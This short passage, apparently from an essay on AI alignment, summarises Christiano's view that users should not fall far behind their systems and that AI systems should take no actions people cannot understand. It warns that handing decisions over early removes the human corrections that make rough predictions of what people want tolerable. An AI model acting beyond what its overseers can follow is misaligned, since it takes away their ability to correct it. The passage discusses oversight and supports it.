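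In Christiano's picture, by contrast, users do not fall far behind their systems, and the systems do not take actions that people cannot understand. He intended this arrangement to last at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable. If developers hand over decisions before then because the decisions have become too hard to follow, they lose the human corrections that made rough predictions tolerable. The system's predictions about what people want would then have to be good enough before the handover.
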